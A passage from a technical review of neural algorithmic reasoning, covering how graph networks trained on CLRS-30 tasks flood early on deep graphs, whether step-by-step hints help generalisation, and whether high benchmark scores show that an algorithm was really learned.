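| 24.5 | 33 | 56.5 | 53 |
| 42 | 42 | 74 | 70.5 |

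No network matched the counting prediction. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi classified the three networks that normally flood latest as drifting and the other three as mixed, across all the values of $k$ they tried. In the mixed networks, typical steps brought the flood closer, but more slowly than steps with an unusual input.

Nodes that the search cannot yet have influenced show the drift directly. At step 10, a node 20 hops from the source has received no information from the reached part of the graph, so its score for being reached should stay low. With a high neighbour count, the score rose step by step until it crossed the threshold for marking the node as reached. With a typical count, it rose at most a fifth as much over the same steps.

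### Sums that grow with the graph

Removing the neighbour count from the inputs fixed this processor completely, but a network can also get the count through its aggregation. A sum of the neighbours' vectors grows with the number of neighbours, whereas an average, which the original processor used, stays in the same range however many there are.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi removed the neighbour count and replaced the averages with sums. On the long chains, 15 of 23 networks then failed under standard training, while none that used averages did. When they changed the training procedure so that the correction signal no longer passed back from one step to the previous one, 10 of 23 still failed. Of the 25 failures, 10 were floods, 14 were stalls (the network marked nodes too late or never), and one was both.

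The size of the sums explains many of these failures but not all. Nodes in the chains sum over 15 to 18 neighbours, compared with a median of 5 in training. Scaling both sums down to the equivalent of five neighbours repaired 17 of the 25 failing networks. The other eight still failed, and Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi have no explanation for the stalls.

### Floods in the benchmark's own networks

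The standard SALSA-CLRS networks take no neighbour count and use a maximum instead of a sum, so Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi expected at most one seed of each network to flood. They trained the networks with the benchmark's code and hints, and kept only the seeds that had learned the marks well on 16-node graphs. On the longest chains, GIN flooded in three of seven seeds, PGN in one of ten and RecGNN in none of eight.

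The four networks began to flood at about steps 18, 28, 39 and 94. Each began at nearly the same step in sparse mazes as in dense chains, so an unusual number of neighbours cannot be the trigger here. The pattern looks more like counting steps, but nobody has yet tested what information the networks carry from one step to the next.

Most of the benchmark's test graphs are too shallow to reveal such a fault because their searches end before step 18. The Delaunay graphs with 1,600 nodes are deep enough. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi examined 200 of them, and one GIN network flooded on 199.

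However, floods are not the main reason these networks give wrong answers on deep graphs. The benchmark's networks predict parents separately from the marks, and on the longest chains their parent pointers were poor whether or not they flooded. RecGNN never flooded there but got only 48% of pointers right, compared with 19% for always choosing the lowest-numbered neighbour.

### Repair by dense training graphs

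The most reliable fix was to add a few dense graphs to the training set. Each row below is for 23 new networks trained on the original 6,000 graphs plus added graphs of one kind, with the neighbour count as an input.

| Added graphs | Mean neighbours per node | Deepest search | Exact on long chains | Node-level score, 800-node Erdős–Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 8 | 17 of 23 | 58.1% |
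| 2,000 sparse grids of 96 nodes | 3.4 | 26 | 22 of 23 | 44.1% |
| 2,000 chains of 4 cliques, 64 nodes | 15.2 | 7 | 23 of 23 | 100% |
| 200 chains of 8 cliques, 128 nodes | 15.2 | 15 | 23 of 23 | 100% |

Adding four-clique chains to the training set removed every flood, even though the chains are no deeper than the original training graphs. Adding grids, which are much deeper, left one flood, and accuracy on the 800-node graphs fell. The original training set lacked dense graphs, and more depth did not make up for that. With the chains added, the networks also became exact on graphs where the scaled neighbour count reached 4.6, although it only went up to about 2.25 in the chains themselves.

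All the added graphs have more than 16 nodes, so these results do not measure generalization from the benchmark's training sizes. They do show that 200 well-chosen graphs can enable a network to generalize to graphs with 1,024 nodes.

Changing the training procedure was less dependable. With the original processor, blocking the correction signal between steps reduced the number of flooding networks from 6 of 23 to none. The difference has a p-value of 0.031 on its own but 0.16 after adjusting for the paper's eight main comparisons, so it could be chance. The block also didn't prevent flooding in the networks with sums, and the networks it did protect flooded when the neighbour input increased further. A stateless version, which carries no vectors between steps and resembles the earlier ForgetNet design, was exact on the long chains with every seed but still made errors on the 800-node graphs.

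All of this evidence concerns breadth-first search, and most of it comes from one small processor, so the causes could differ for other algorithms. Even within breadth-first search, one variant of the processor fits neither pattern. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi replaced the gated unit with a simpler update that adds each message to the old vector and rescales the result. Under standard training, all 23 networks with this update failed on the long chains. The floods began at the second or third step, and neither resets nor a fixed neighbour count of 1.0 repaired any of them. Adding the 200 dense graphs to the training set made 22 of the 23 exact on those chains.

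## Do hints improve accuracy on larger inputs?

Training on hints usually does not improve a network's answers on larger inputs, and it often makes them worse. Mahdavi and colleagues trained three CLRS-30 processors with and without hints, and all three had higher average scores at 64 nodes without them. The highest average score of 2026 also comes from a network that uses no hints.

Hints do help in some cases, most of all on depth-first search and dynamic programming. A 2023 method called Hint-ReLIC made them much more effective by changing how the loss uses them.

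### The arguments on each side

Veličković and colleagues included hints in CLRS-30 because training on targets for each step should rule out functions that get the right answers on small inputs without following the algorithm's steps. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (Bevilacqua, Nikiforou et al., 2023) describes the usual expectation that hints reduce overfitting, because the extra targets constrain the network's internal vectors and leave it less freedom to fit details of the training set.

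They also report that hints have helped less than expected. Hints made networks follow the algorithm's steps more closely but improved the final answer less. They attribute this to most networks now receiving the original input again at every step, which improves the final answer more than predicting hints does.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, argue that hints have drawbacks. Someone has to design them by hand for every algorithm, and hints that suit a message-passing network may not suit a transformer. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that collecting hints may be infeasible for NP-hard problems.

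Hints also impose a sequential order. Insertion sort places one element at a time, but a graph network can compare every pair of elements at once. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova decoded the pointers a network would output if stopped after each step of sorting 64 elements, and compared them with its final pointers. Without hints, almost all the pointers reached their final values within the first few steps, whereas with hints they did so more gradually, in an order closer to the algorithm's.

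The network may learn the hints as a separate task without using them for the answer, or it may not learn them at all. In either case, the hints can't help much. A hint-trained network has one decoder for hints and another for the final answer. In insertion sort, the hints include the current order of the list, so the two decoders should predict the same order by the end of the run. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found that the network struggled to learn this relation. Mylonas and Spyropoulos found a different problem in the benchmark's own insertion-sort baseline, where the output loss fell quickly while the hint loss barely moved.

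### The first processors with and without hints

Mahdavi and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on all thirty tasks, with three seeds each. The scores are averages at 64 nodes.

| Processor | With hints | Without hints | Tasks better with hints | Tasks better without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message-passing network | 51.02% | 60.04% | 8 | 22 |
| Pointer graph network | 52.31% | 57.02% | 10 | 20 |
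| Graph attention network | 44.69% | 49.53% | 14 | 16 |

Dropping hints raised the average scores by 4.7 to 9.0 points, but the graph attention network did better with hints on almost half of the tasks.

The averages with hints for the first two processors come from the original baselines, which used partial teacher forcing. Ibarz and colleagues later found that teacher forcing hurt accuracy, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from how those networks received their hints rather than from the hints themselves.

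The second difference affects only the pointer graph network, which takes some of its edges from the hints. Without hints, it has no edges on tasks that don't come with a graph, such as sorting. Its nodes then never exchange messages, which makes it equivalent to Deep Sets. That could have helped it sort, because Deep Sets had sorted better than the pointer graph network in the original benchmark.

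### Dropping the targets but keeping the computation

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova pointed out that, more generally, ordinary no-hint training changes both the network's objective and its computation. In a standard hint-trained network, every step includes an extra stage that decodes the predicted hints and encodes them again for the next step. Ordinary no-hint training removes this stage along with the hint targets, so a change in accuracy could come from either.

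Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's modified no-hint mode restores the stage by having the network compute a mark for every pair of nodes at each step and feed it back at the next, but the training data do not specify what the marks should be. They used the same format for every task because the benchmark's own hint formats differ between algorithms, and they thought that even an unsupervised copy of a format might steer the network towards the original algorithm.

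With Triplet-GMPNN, plain no-hint training beat the hint baseline on 12 of 18 tasks, and the modified mode beat it on 14. On articulation points, plain no-hint training scored 82.0%, the hint baseline 88.9% and the modified mode 94.6%. Comparing only the first two would suggest that hints help on this task.

But the modified mode differs from plain no-hint training in two other ways. It runs for a number of steps proportional to the input size, rather than the number the reference algorithm takes. It also omits the position labels unless the answer depends on them, which removes a known cause of errors on larger inputs. The gains on most tasks could therefore come from any of the three changes.

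Rodionov and Prokhorenkova kept the position labels on topological sort, and the score still rose from 84.3% to 94.6%, with standard errors of about one point or less. Either the restored stage or the new step count must have caused that gain. On binary search, however, the score fell from 93.2% to 85.3%.

### Hint-ReLIC

Bevilacqua and colleagues kept the hints but changed what the network learns from them. They reasoned that a single step of an algorithm usually depends on only a small part of the input. For example, bubble sort begins by comparing 2 with 1 and swapping them on both [2, 1, 3] and [2, 1, 5, 3]. A network that has learned this step should therefore treat the two lists alike at this point, even though one is longer. It needn't treat [2, 5, 1, 3] the same way, because the first comparison there is between 2 and 5.

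The method, Hint-ReLIC, builds such pairs during training. It takes an input at some step and adds elements that cannot affect what the algorithm does next. For bubble sort, it can add them at the end of the list. For depth-first search, which prefers low-numbered nodes, it can add nodes with higher numbers than the node the search is visiting. It builds the larger input this way without having to run the algorithm on it.

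The loss then pushes the network to represent the next step in the same way for both inputs. Suppose that the search is about to make node 2 the parent of node 4. The network has one vector for the possibility that 4's parent is 2, another for the possibility that it is 1, and so on. The vector for the correct parent in the original graph should be similar to the vector for the same parent in the enlarged graph, and different from the vectors for all the other candidates. With one enlarged version $x'_t$ of each state $x_t$, the loss at step $t$ is

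$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\sum_{i} \log \frac{\exp \phi\big(f(x_t, i),\, f(x'_t, i)\big)}{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp \phi\big(f(x_t, i),\, f(x'_t, j)\big)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here $i$ is a correct hint value, such as "2 is the parent of 4", $j$ runs over the alternatives, $f$ gives the network's vector for each, and $\phi$ measures how similar two vectors are. The loss is contrastive because it compares one matching pair with many that don't match. The KL term penalises differences between the probabilities that the network assigns on the two inputs, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The whole expression replaces the usual loss for predicting the next hint.

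Bevilacqua and colleagues prove that if irrelevant additions don't change the network's vectors in this contrastive task, they don't change its prediction of the next step either. The proof does not guarantee that training will produce such vectors, or that the network will stay accurate after many steps on a much larger input.

They also added a simpler change, *pointer reversal*. For each hint that contains a pointer from one node to another, a second hint records the pointer in the opposite direction, so each node also has a record of which nodes point to it. Over 17 tasks, reversal alone raised the hint baseline's average from 78.9% to 80.4%, and reversal with the new loss raised it to 93.0%. The enlarged inputs had at most one more node than the largest training input, so the improvement at 64 nodes did not come from training on large graphs.

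Hint-ReLIC beat plain no-hint training on 15 of the 17 tasks, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of hints. Hint-ReLIC also uses knowledge about which additions to an input leave a step of the algorithm unchanged, and the no-hint training used no such knowledge.

### A contrastive loss without hints

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova supplied similar knowledge without intermediate states. Every comparison-based sorting algorithm takes the same steps on two lists whose elements are in the same relative order, such as [5, 2, 4, 3, 1] and [50, 11, 30, 12, 3]. The network can therefore learn that only the order matters without being shown how any particular algorithm sorts.

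Take an input with $n$ nodes and a matching input, which every algorithm in the chosen family would process in the same way. After a given step, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between the vector of node $i$ in the first input and the vector of node $j$ in the second. The loss for node $i$ at that step is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

The paper prints $i$ for both indices in the denominator, but the loss only makes sense with a separate index $j$ running over all nodes. Training pairs each input with one matching input, sums this loss over all nodes and steps, and adds the sum to the loss on the final answer.

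Suppose each list has three elements, and the first element's vector has a similarity of 3 to that of the corresponding element in the other list, and of 1 and 0 to those of the other two. The fraction is $e^3/(e^3 + e^1 + e^0) = 0.84$, and the loss is 0.17. If all three similarities were equal, the fraction would be 1/3 and the loss 1.10. Training therefore pushes the network to give corresponding elements similar vectors, whatever their values.

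Hint-ReLIC uses the recorded steps to identify which parts of an input matter at each point. This loss applies to whole inputs and lets the network find its own method. The two matching inputs are also the same size, so the loss doesn't directly involve larger inputs.

The method works only where matching inputs are easy to construct. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used it for sorting, finding the minimum, binary search and minimum spanning trees, where the relative order of the edge weights determines the tree. For shortest paths, multiplying every edge length by the same factor leaves the steps unchanged, but the network already rescales its vectors internally, so it would learn little from such pairs.

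### Heapsort under five kinds of training

The next table gives node-level scores, in percent, at 64 nodes for all five kinds of training. Bevilacqua and colleagues ran the hint baseline, plain no-hint training and Hint-ReLIC, mostly with three seeds. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova ran the other two with five seeds.

| Task | Hint baseline | Plain no-hint | Modified no-hint | Modified no-hint, contrastive | Hint-ReLIC |
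|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation points | 88.93 | 81.97 | 94.55 | – | 98.45 |
| Bridges | 93.75 | 95.62 | 98.91 | – | 99.32 |
| Depth-first search | 39.71 | 33.94 | 34.52 | – | – |
| Strongly connected components | 38.53 | 57.63 | 66.38 | – | 76.79 |
| Topological sort | 87.27 | 84.29 | 94.58 | – | 96.59 |
| Bellman-Ford | 96.67 | 93.26 | 95.25 | – | 95.54 |
| Breadth-first search | 99.64 | 99.89 | 99.95 | – | 99.00 |
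| Shortest paths in acyclic graphs | 88.12 | 97.62 | 98.18 | – | 98.17 |
| Dijkstra | 93.41 | 95.01 | 96.97 | – | 97.74 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 46.51 | 40.80 | 42.16 | – | 72.23 |
| Kruskal | 91.18 | 92.28 | 92.89 | 93.15 | 96.01 |
| Prim | 87.64 | 85.33 | 85.70 | 85.20 | 87.97 |
| Insertion sort | 75.28 | 77.29 | 90.67 | 98.74 | 92.70 |
| Bubble sort | 79.87 | 81.32 | 90.67 | 98.74 | 92.94 |
| Quicksort | 70.53 | 71.60 | 90.67 | 98.74 | 93.30 |
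| Heapsort | 32.12 | 68.50 | 90.67 | 98.74 | 95.16 |
| Binary search | 74.60 | 93.21 | 85.29 | 87.12 | 89.68 |
| Minimum | 97.78 | 99.24 | 99.98 | 99.99 | 99.37 |

Heapsort shows the largest differences. The algorithm arranges the list into a heap, a tree in which no element is larger than the one above it, and then repeatedly removes the largest element. Its hints must describe the heap as well as the order of the list. The hint baseline scored 32.1%, less than half its score on any other sorting task, although the correct output is the same sorted list in every task.

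Dropping the hints more than doubled the score, to 68.5%. The modified mode raised it to 90.7%, and the contrastive loss raised it to 98.7%. Hint-ReLIC reached 95.2% with the same algorithm's hints, so the baseline's low score came from how it used them. Pointer reversal alone had raised the score only modestly, to 49.1%.

The 90.7% has a standard error of 8.2 points over five seeds, a standard deviation of about 18, so it is not reliably different from Hint-ReLIC's 95.2%. The contrastive loss reduced the standard error to 1.1 points, making the results more consistent between seeds as well as better on average.

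The modified mode has the same score on all four sorting tasks because it trains without hints, and the tasks differ only in their hints. If sorting counts as one task, it beats the hint baseline on 11 of 15 tasks instead of 14 of 18.

The contrastive loss helped much less on tasks other than sorting. It added 1.8 points on binary search and changed both spanning-tree scores by half a point or less. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that algorithms with long chains of dependent steps need stronger guidance than a loss that teaches the model that only the order matters.

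### Where hints help

The ordinary hint baseline beats the modified no-hint mode on four tasks: depth-first search, Bellman-Ford, Floyd-Warshall and Prim's algorithm. Only the 5.2-point lead on depth-first search is clearly larger than the variation between seeds.

On Floyd-Warshall, accuracy depends far more on how hints are used in training than on whether they are used. Hint-ReLIC scored 72.2%, ordinary hint training 46.5%, and the modified no-hint mode 42.2%. The final pointers alone give the network little guidance about the many updates to the algorithm's table of distances.

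A network better suited to storing the algorithm's table does not need hints. *FloydNet*, which keeps a vector for every pair of nodes, reached 96.2% on Floyd-Warshall without hints and only 64.2% with them. Its appendix reports results with and without hints for 21 tasks, and the two differed by more than one point on 13 of them.

| Task at 64 nodes | With hints | Without hints | Effect of hints, in points |
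|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 100.00% | 75.10% | +24.9 |
| Longest common subsequence | 95.70% | 86.10% | +9.6 |
| Optimal binary search tree | 82.87% | 74.50% | +8.4 |
| Matrix chain multiplication | 91.50% | 85.15% | +6.4 |
| Maximum subarray | 86.20% | 80.57% | +5.6 |
| Activity selection | 95.30% | 93.40% | +1.9 |
| Dijkstra | 97.67% | 99.40% | −1.7 |
| Shortest paths in acyclic graphs | 96.80% | 100.00% | −3.2 |
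| Graham scan | 88.80% | 99.63% | −10.8 |
| Segment intersection | 79.10% | 99.90% | −20.8 |
| Quickselect | 52.60% | 80.33% | −27.7 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 64.20% | 96.20% | −32.0 |
| Binary search | 24.70% | 94.47% | −69.8 |

Across the 21 tasks, average accuracy was 87.9% with hints and 93.1% without. On the other nine tasks, the networks with hints ran out of memory, while those without hints scored at least 99% on eight and 90% on strongly connected components.

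Predicting hints takes so much memory that the networks with hints had only 8 layers, while those without had 32 to 80. *FloydNet* therefore cautions against concluding that hints are inherently harmful. The large drops in accuracy with hints may be partly due to having fewer layers. The gains are harder to dismiss, because on six tasks a much shallower network with hints did better than a deep one without them.

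Three of those six are the benchmark's dynamic-programming tasks, and the usual method for maximum subarray also builds its answer from running results. In such algorithms, each intermediate value depends on earlier ones, and a network trained only on answers has to learn that dependence itself. Mohsenvand found that training on answers alone did not achieve this for the optimal binary search tree. A search through simple programs did find a correct rule from 200 training inputs, but Mohsenvand had designed the search space knowing the solution.

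Hints may not be needed to match FloydNet's published scores. Mohsenvand's general block, trained without hints, beat those scores or came within a point of them on 28 of the 30 tasks, including all of the dynamic-programming tasks. It scored 73.0% on depth-first search, compared with FloydNet's 100%, and was two points lower on task scheduling.

Depth-first search has the strongest record of gains from hints. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova note that Bevilacqua and colleagues reached a perfect score on it with a simpler technique than Hint-ReLIC. The technique was probably pointer reversal, since *FloydNet* lists 100% for Triplet-GMPNN on this task alongside several scores that match the reversal runs. Reversed pointers could help because the search has to return from a finished node to its parent, and the pointers then identify the parent's children. But hints are not essential here either,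 because Mohsenvand's cold block solved the task at 64 nodes without them.

Networks that keep their state discrete depend more on intermediate targets. Mohsenvand reports that the model in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* gets only 79% of nodes right on breadth-first search in 64-node graphs when trained without hints. The discrete insertion sort of Mylonas and Spyropoulos is exact on lists of 128 elements when the algorithm's inner loop gets extra supervision, but without it the model fails even at its training length.

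### Hints at ten times the training size

*FloydNet* also reports results at 160 nodes, in a separate set-up modelled on SALSA-CLRS. These are node-level scores on random graphs.

| Task at 160 nodes | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Dijkstra | 75.2% | 99.3% |
| Spanning tree | 38.9% | 97.6% |
| Depth-first search | 26.4% | 60.6% |

On depth-first search, hints raised the score from 75.1% to 100% at 64 nodes, four times the training size, but lowered it at ten times the training size. The two tests differ in more than size, so the larger graphs may not be the only reason for the reversal.

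Hints also lowered most scores of the SALSA-CLRS baselines, which used them only as training targets. Since these models did not feed predicted hints back into the network, having to predict the intermediate states was enough to lower those scores.

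## Does a high score show that the model learned the algorithm?

A high score shows only that the network's outputs are right on most of the test inputs. Saying that a network has learned an algorithm usually means that its outputs are right on every valid input, or that it reaches them by the algorithm's own steps, and a high score doesn't establish either. One network found 98% of the bridges in the benchmark's 64-node graphs but failed almost completely on a different kind of graph. Another was trained on the steps of insertion sort but often had the whole list in order about ten steps before insertion sort would.

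A network can also be right on every input without following the reference steps, because several algorithms can solve the same problem. A network whose steps match on some inputs may also not match on others. The networks with premature floods, for example, had reproduced every hint on their training graphs. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) therefore measures accuracy, which it calls effectiveness, separately from faithfulness, which is how closely a network's internal workings resemble the algorithm's.

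### The bridges test

A bridge is an edge whose removal disconnects the graph. In the five-node example from the first section, edge 4–5 is a bridge because node 5 has no other connection. Edge 1–2 is not a bridge, because node 2 can still reach node 1 through nodes 4 and 3. The CLRS-30 task is to mark every bridge in a graph. Mahdavi and colleagues built a network that combines message passing with attention over pairs of nodes, and it scored 98.7% on this task at 64 nodes. The original baseline had scored about 72%.

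They then found that the bridges in the test graphs were mostly chains branching off one well-connected part, as 4–5 does. A simple rule finds all of these: mark any edge that leads to a node with no other neighbour, remove that node, and repeat. The rule never marks a wrong edge, but it misses every bridge that has a well-connected group of nodes at both ends.

Random graphs almost never contain a bridge of that kind between two large groups. If each pair of 64 nodes shares an edge with probability 0.1, a graph has on average about 0.6 nodes with a single neighbour, each at the end of a bridge. For a bridge to join two groups of 32 nodes, exactly one of the 1,024 possible edges between the groups must be present. The expected number of such splits per graph is about $10^{-27}$. Changing the density doesn't help much, because sparser graphs mostly add trivial bridges and denser ones have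 no bridges.

Mahdavi and colleagues therefore built their own test from pairs of graphs. Each graph consists of two random communities with an edge between them. In one graph, this edge is the only connection between the communities, so it is a bridge. In the other, a second edge joins them, so the first is not a bridge. The network gets the pair right only if it classifies the first edge correctly in both graphs. Bridges inside the communities don't count, since most of them may be trivial.

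Random guessing gets 25% of pairs right, but the network got only seven of 1,000 right, or 0.7%. A network can score this far below chance by giving the same answer for both graphs in each pair, which gets every pair wrong even though half of the individual answers are right. Mahdavi and colleagues report that the network failed to detect the bridge between the communities, which suggests that it nearly always answered "not a bridge".

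They tested only one network and did not identify the rule it had learned. But higher scores on the benchmark's own graphs, such as Hint-ReLIC's 99.3%, cannot rule out the same fault, because a network that only recognised chains could score just as high.

### Sorted lists after three steps

The hints for insertion sort let us check the steps directly. Mylonas and Spyropoulos also tracked the accuracy of one representative hint in the baseline whose hint loss barely fell during training. That accuracy stayed low at all 15 steps.

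They then took the node vectors after each processor step for 64 lists of 16 elements and passed them through the final-answer decoder, which the network normally uses only at the end. The decoded output was already a fully sorted list for 5 inputs at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 by step 10.

The reference algorithm finished 5 of these lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15. Insertion sort places the last element at step 15, so it can finish earlier only if that element is the largest. This happens in one random list out of 16, or about 4 in 64. At step 4, insertion sort has sorted only the first five elements, whereas the network's vectors already gave the complete order for half of the lists.

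Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this "rush-to-output" behaviour. Their evidence covers one algorithm and lists of the training length, so it doesn't show how the network behaves on longer lists. The loss curves cover 1,000 training updates, a tenth of the usual number, and the hint loss might have fallen later. Mylonas and Spyropoulos also acknowledge that an early sorted output does not show which procedure produced it.

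Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also found that pointers settled early on lists of 64 elements, though more gradually with hints than without. They measured how soon a network settles on an output, whether or not the output is right. Mylonas and Spyropoulos used a stricter count, which excludes a list if even one pointer is wrong.

The two studies suggest different effects of hint training. In the 2023 comparison, networks trained with hints showed some sign of the sequential order, while in the 2026 diagnosis, half of the lists were complete by step 4 despite the hints. Differences in list length, measures and amount of training may all contribute. But in both studies, the hint predictions were a poor indicator of how the network reached its answer.

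### Trained networks beside exact ones

Saldyt and Kambhampati compared trained networks with networks that run the algorithm exactly. They built the exact ones by neural compilation, which translates an algorithm's update rule into weights without training. The compiled network for Bellman-Ford needs about 500 parameters. Each node's vector has four entries: the distance so far, whether the search has reached the node, its parent and its own label. The attention weights, which set how much each neighbour contributes, select the neighbour on the shortest route.

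Saldyt and Kambhampati then trained ordinary graph attention networks at least 128 times. On inputs larger than those in training, the networks averaged 94.8% on breadth-first search and 86.6% on Bellman-Ford. They also checked whether the networks predicted the hints correctly at each step, and whether their attention weights selected the same neighbours as the compiled network's. On both measures, the trained networks resembled the algorithm early in the run and then diverged from it. How closely a network followed the algorithm, by either measure, was not strongly related to its accuracy.

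Part of the mismatch on Bellman-Ford may come from the architecture. In the standard graph attention network, edge lengths affect the attention weights and the final decoder, but not the values that nodes pass to one another, so the network has no natural way to add up path lengths. When Saldyt and Kambhampati included edge lengths in those values, the average score rose to 90.7% and the standard deviation fell from 6.0 points to 1.4. The best run barely improved, from 92.2% to 92.7%, so some of the original networks already scored about as well without the change.

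Both measures could understate how faithfully a network follows the algorithm. Saldyt and Kambhampati note that the breadth-first search networks may have tracked the reached nodes in a form that the hint decoder failed to read. The compiled network is also only one implementation of the algorithm, and a network with 128 numbers per node could carry out the same steps with different attention weights.

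Still, training never found an exact solution in the small networks, even though compilation proves that one exists. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained minimal networks with 1,024 random seeds, and the best Bellman-Ford score was 88.8%. When they continued training from compiled weights, which solve the task exactly, accuracy fell to between 80% and 83% on average and varied widely with the order of the training data.

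Mirjanić and colleagues found that their simplified network resembled Bellman-Ford more closely. They compared its final pointers with those of the true algorithm and of three deliberately faulty versions, which compare single edges instead of whole paths, multiply distances by a constant, or add noise to distances. The network's pointers agreed best with those of the true algorithm and were far from those of the version that compares single edges.

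They also looked for the algorithm in the network's vectors, using a way of changing edge lengths that leaves its choices the same. Give each node $u$ an arbitrary number $h(u)$, and change the length of every edge to

$$w'(u,v) = w(u,v) + h(u) - h(v)$$

Along a path, the added terms cancel except at the two ends, so all routes between the same two nodes change in length by the same amount. Bellman-Ford therefore makes the same choices at every step. When Mirjanić and colleagues plotted the network's vectors, graphs related in this way formed clearly separate clusters. The network had learned something close to the algorithm's decisions, even though it sometimes overwrote correct pointers.

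### When a shortcut is a valid algorithm

A network that departs from the reference steps may be following a different, equally correct algorithm. Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023) argue in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution* that textbook algorithms suit a single processor, whereas a graph network updates all its nodes at once. If an algorithm performs one operation at a time, at most one of $n$ nodes does useful work in each step. The network also has to learn to preserve the other nodes' contents and ignore the messages they receive.

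They compared networks trained on hints from parallel algorithms with networks trained on hints from sequential ones. Parallel search compares every item with the target at once. Odd-even sort swaps neighbouring pairs that are out of order, alternating between two sets of pairs. For strongly connected components, the parallel method searches forwards and backwards from a node and keeps the nodes that both searches reach. The table gives node-level scores, in percent, at 64 nodes after 2,000 training updates, averaged over three seeds.

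| Processor | Binary search | Parallel search | Bubble sort | Odd-even sort | Components, sequential | Components, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | 67.2 | 100 | 57.5 | 77.8 | 26.2 | 41.1 |
| Graph attention | 3.4 | 100 | 28.6 | 34.3 | 28.9 | 76.6 |
| Message passing | 79.8 | 100 | 34.5 | 52.4 | 34.0 | 75.0 |
| Pointer graph | 77.2 | 100 | 50.9 | 62.0 | 35.1 | 82.3 |

The parallel version had the higher average in every comparison, although the sorting scores varied by up to 26 points between seeds. These networks received hints for the parallel algorithms, so the results don't show that a network trained on sequential hints will find a parallel method by itself. But Engelmayer and colleagues cite a precedent, an earlier network trained on Bellman-Ford that computed a shortest path from both ends at once.

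Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that training generally finds parallel algorithms more easily than sequential ones. They rewrote the hints for breadth-first search so that it expanded one neighbour at a time, and the networks still averaged 92.9%. Depth-first search, which is hard to parallelise, averaged 11.7% even with simplified hints, so neither the length nor the complexity of the hints could explain the difference. Newer architectures have solved depth-first search at 64 nodes, so networks can handle at least some sequential algorithms.

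For sorting, a valid parallel method could explain the early solutions. Each element can find its predecessor in a single step by pointing to the largest element smaller than itself:

$$\text{pred}(i) = \underset{j\,:\,x_j < x_i}{\arg\max}\ x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of element $i$, and the smallest element points to itself. On [5, 2, 4, 3, 1], the rule gives the predecessors 4, 1, 3, 2 and 1, the same pointers insertion sort produces after its last insertion. The rule needs only a maximum operation and one round of messages between all pairs of nodes, and it is correct for every list of distinct numbers.

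A slightly different rule is wrong but would be very hard to catch. Suppose that each element considers only elements at most 0.5 below it, and points to itself if there are none. The rule fails whenever two consecutive values in the sorted list are more than 0.5 apart, as in [0.1, 0.9]. For $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, the probability of such a gap is

$$\frac{n-1}{2^n}$$

This is about 1 in 4,400 at 16 elements and $3 \times 10^{-18}$ at 64. The faulty rule would look better on the benchmark's larger test lists, because more numbers in the same range have smaller gaps between them.

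### Evidence that separates the two

These two rules both skip insertion sort's steps, so comparing intermediate states with the hints cannot distinguish them. One way to tell them apart is to test inputs designed to break a suspected shortcut. A list with a wide gap reveals the faulty sorting rule, just as the two-community graphs revealed the bridges network's shortcut.

Another test changes the input in a way that should not change the answer. Squaring positive numbers preserves their order, so it should not change any pointer. But the faulty rule gives a different answer when squaring turns [0.5, 0.95] into [0.25, 0.90]. Rescaling all edge lengths is a similar test for shortest paths, and Mirjanić and colleagues' network failed it.

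Such tests can prove that a shortcut is invalid, but a network that passes them could still fail on other inputs. Stronger evidence comes from extracting the network's rule and examining it. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) did this in *MINAR* for a two-step Bellman-Ford network that was trained on graphs of up to 6 nodes and worked on graphs of up to 200. They compared its behaviour on normal graphs and on copies corrupted by setting all edge lengths to zero and reversing the starting distances. They used the differences to estimate how much each internal connection contributed to the output, then kept the complete paths from input to output that contributed most.

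The method recovered a circuit of 10 connections out of 18,240, the smallest that theory predicts for two steps of Bellman-Ford. This circuit verifiably adds edge lengths to distances and takes the minimum, whatever the size of the graph. The setting was favourable, since the network had a minimum operation built in and its training penalised unnecessary weights. Even so, the full network scored well on large graphs long before training had pruned it down to this circuit.

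He and colleagues also trained a network on Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search together, and found that the network used the shortest-path distance as a shortcut for breadth-first search. This shortcut can be valid when the search only has to determine which nodes are reachable, because a node is reachable exactly when its distance is finite. The Bellman-Ford set-up initially uses 1,000 to represent infinity. A rule that relies on this number is correct as long as every path is shorter than 1,000, so knowing the mechanism also helps us predict where it would fail.

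A proof can cover all inputs of a stated kind without testing. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives such results for breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford on graphs whose nodes have at most a fixed number of neighbours. Graph size is still limited, because these algorithms need a different label for each node and $\ell$ bits provide only $2^\ell$ labels. The network may also need more steps than the textbook algorithm, so even a proof of exact answers does not require it to follow the textbook's steps one by one.

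## Which designs stay exact on larger inputs?

Several designs get every test instance right on inputs much larger than those in training. The networks in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, for example, trained on graphs of up to 16 nodes and then solved every 1,600-node test graph on six tasks.

Most of these designs limit what the network carries from one step to the next, so that small errors cannot build up. But researchers have to supply part of the algorithm by hand, such as the arithmetic, the possible intermediate states or the order in which to call subroutines.

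### Subroutines and interfaces

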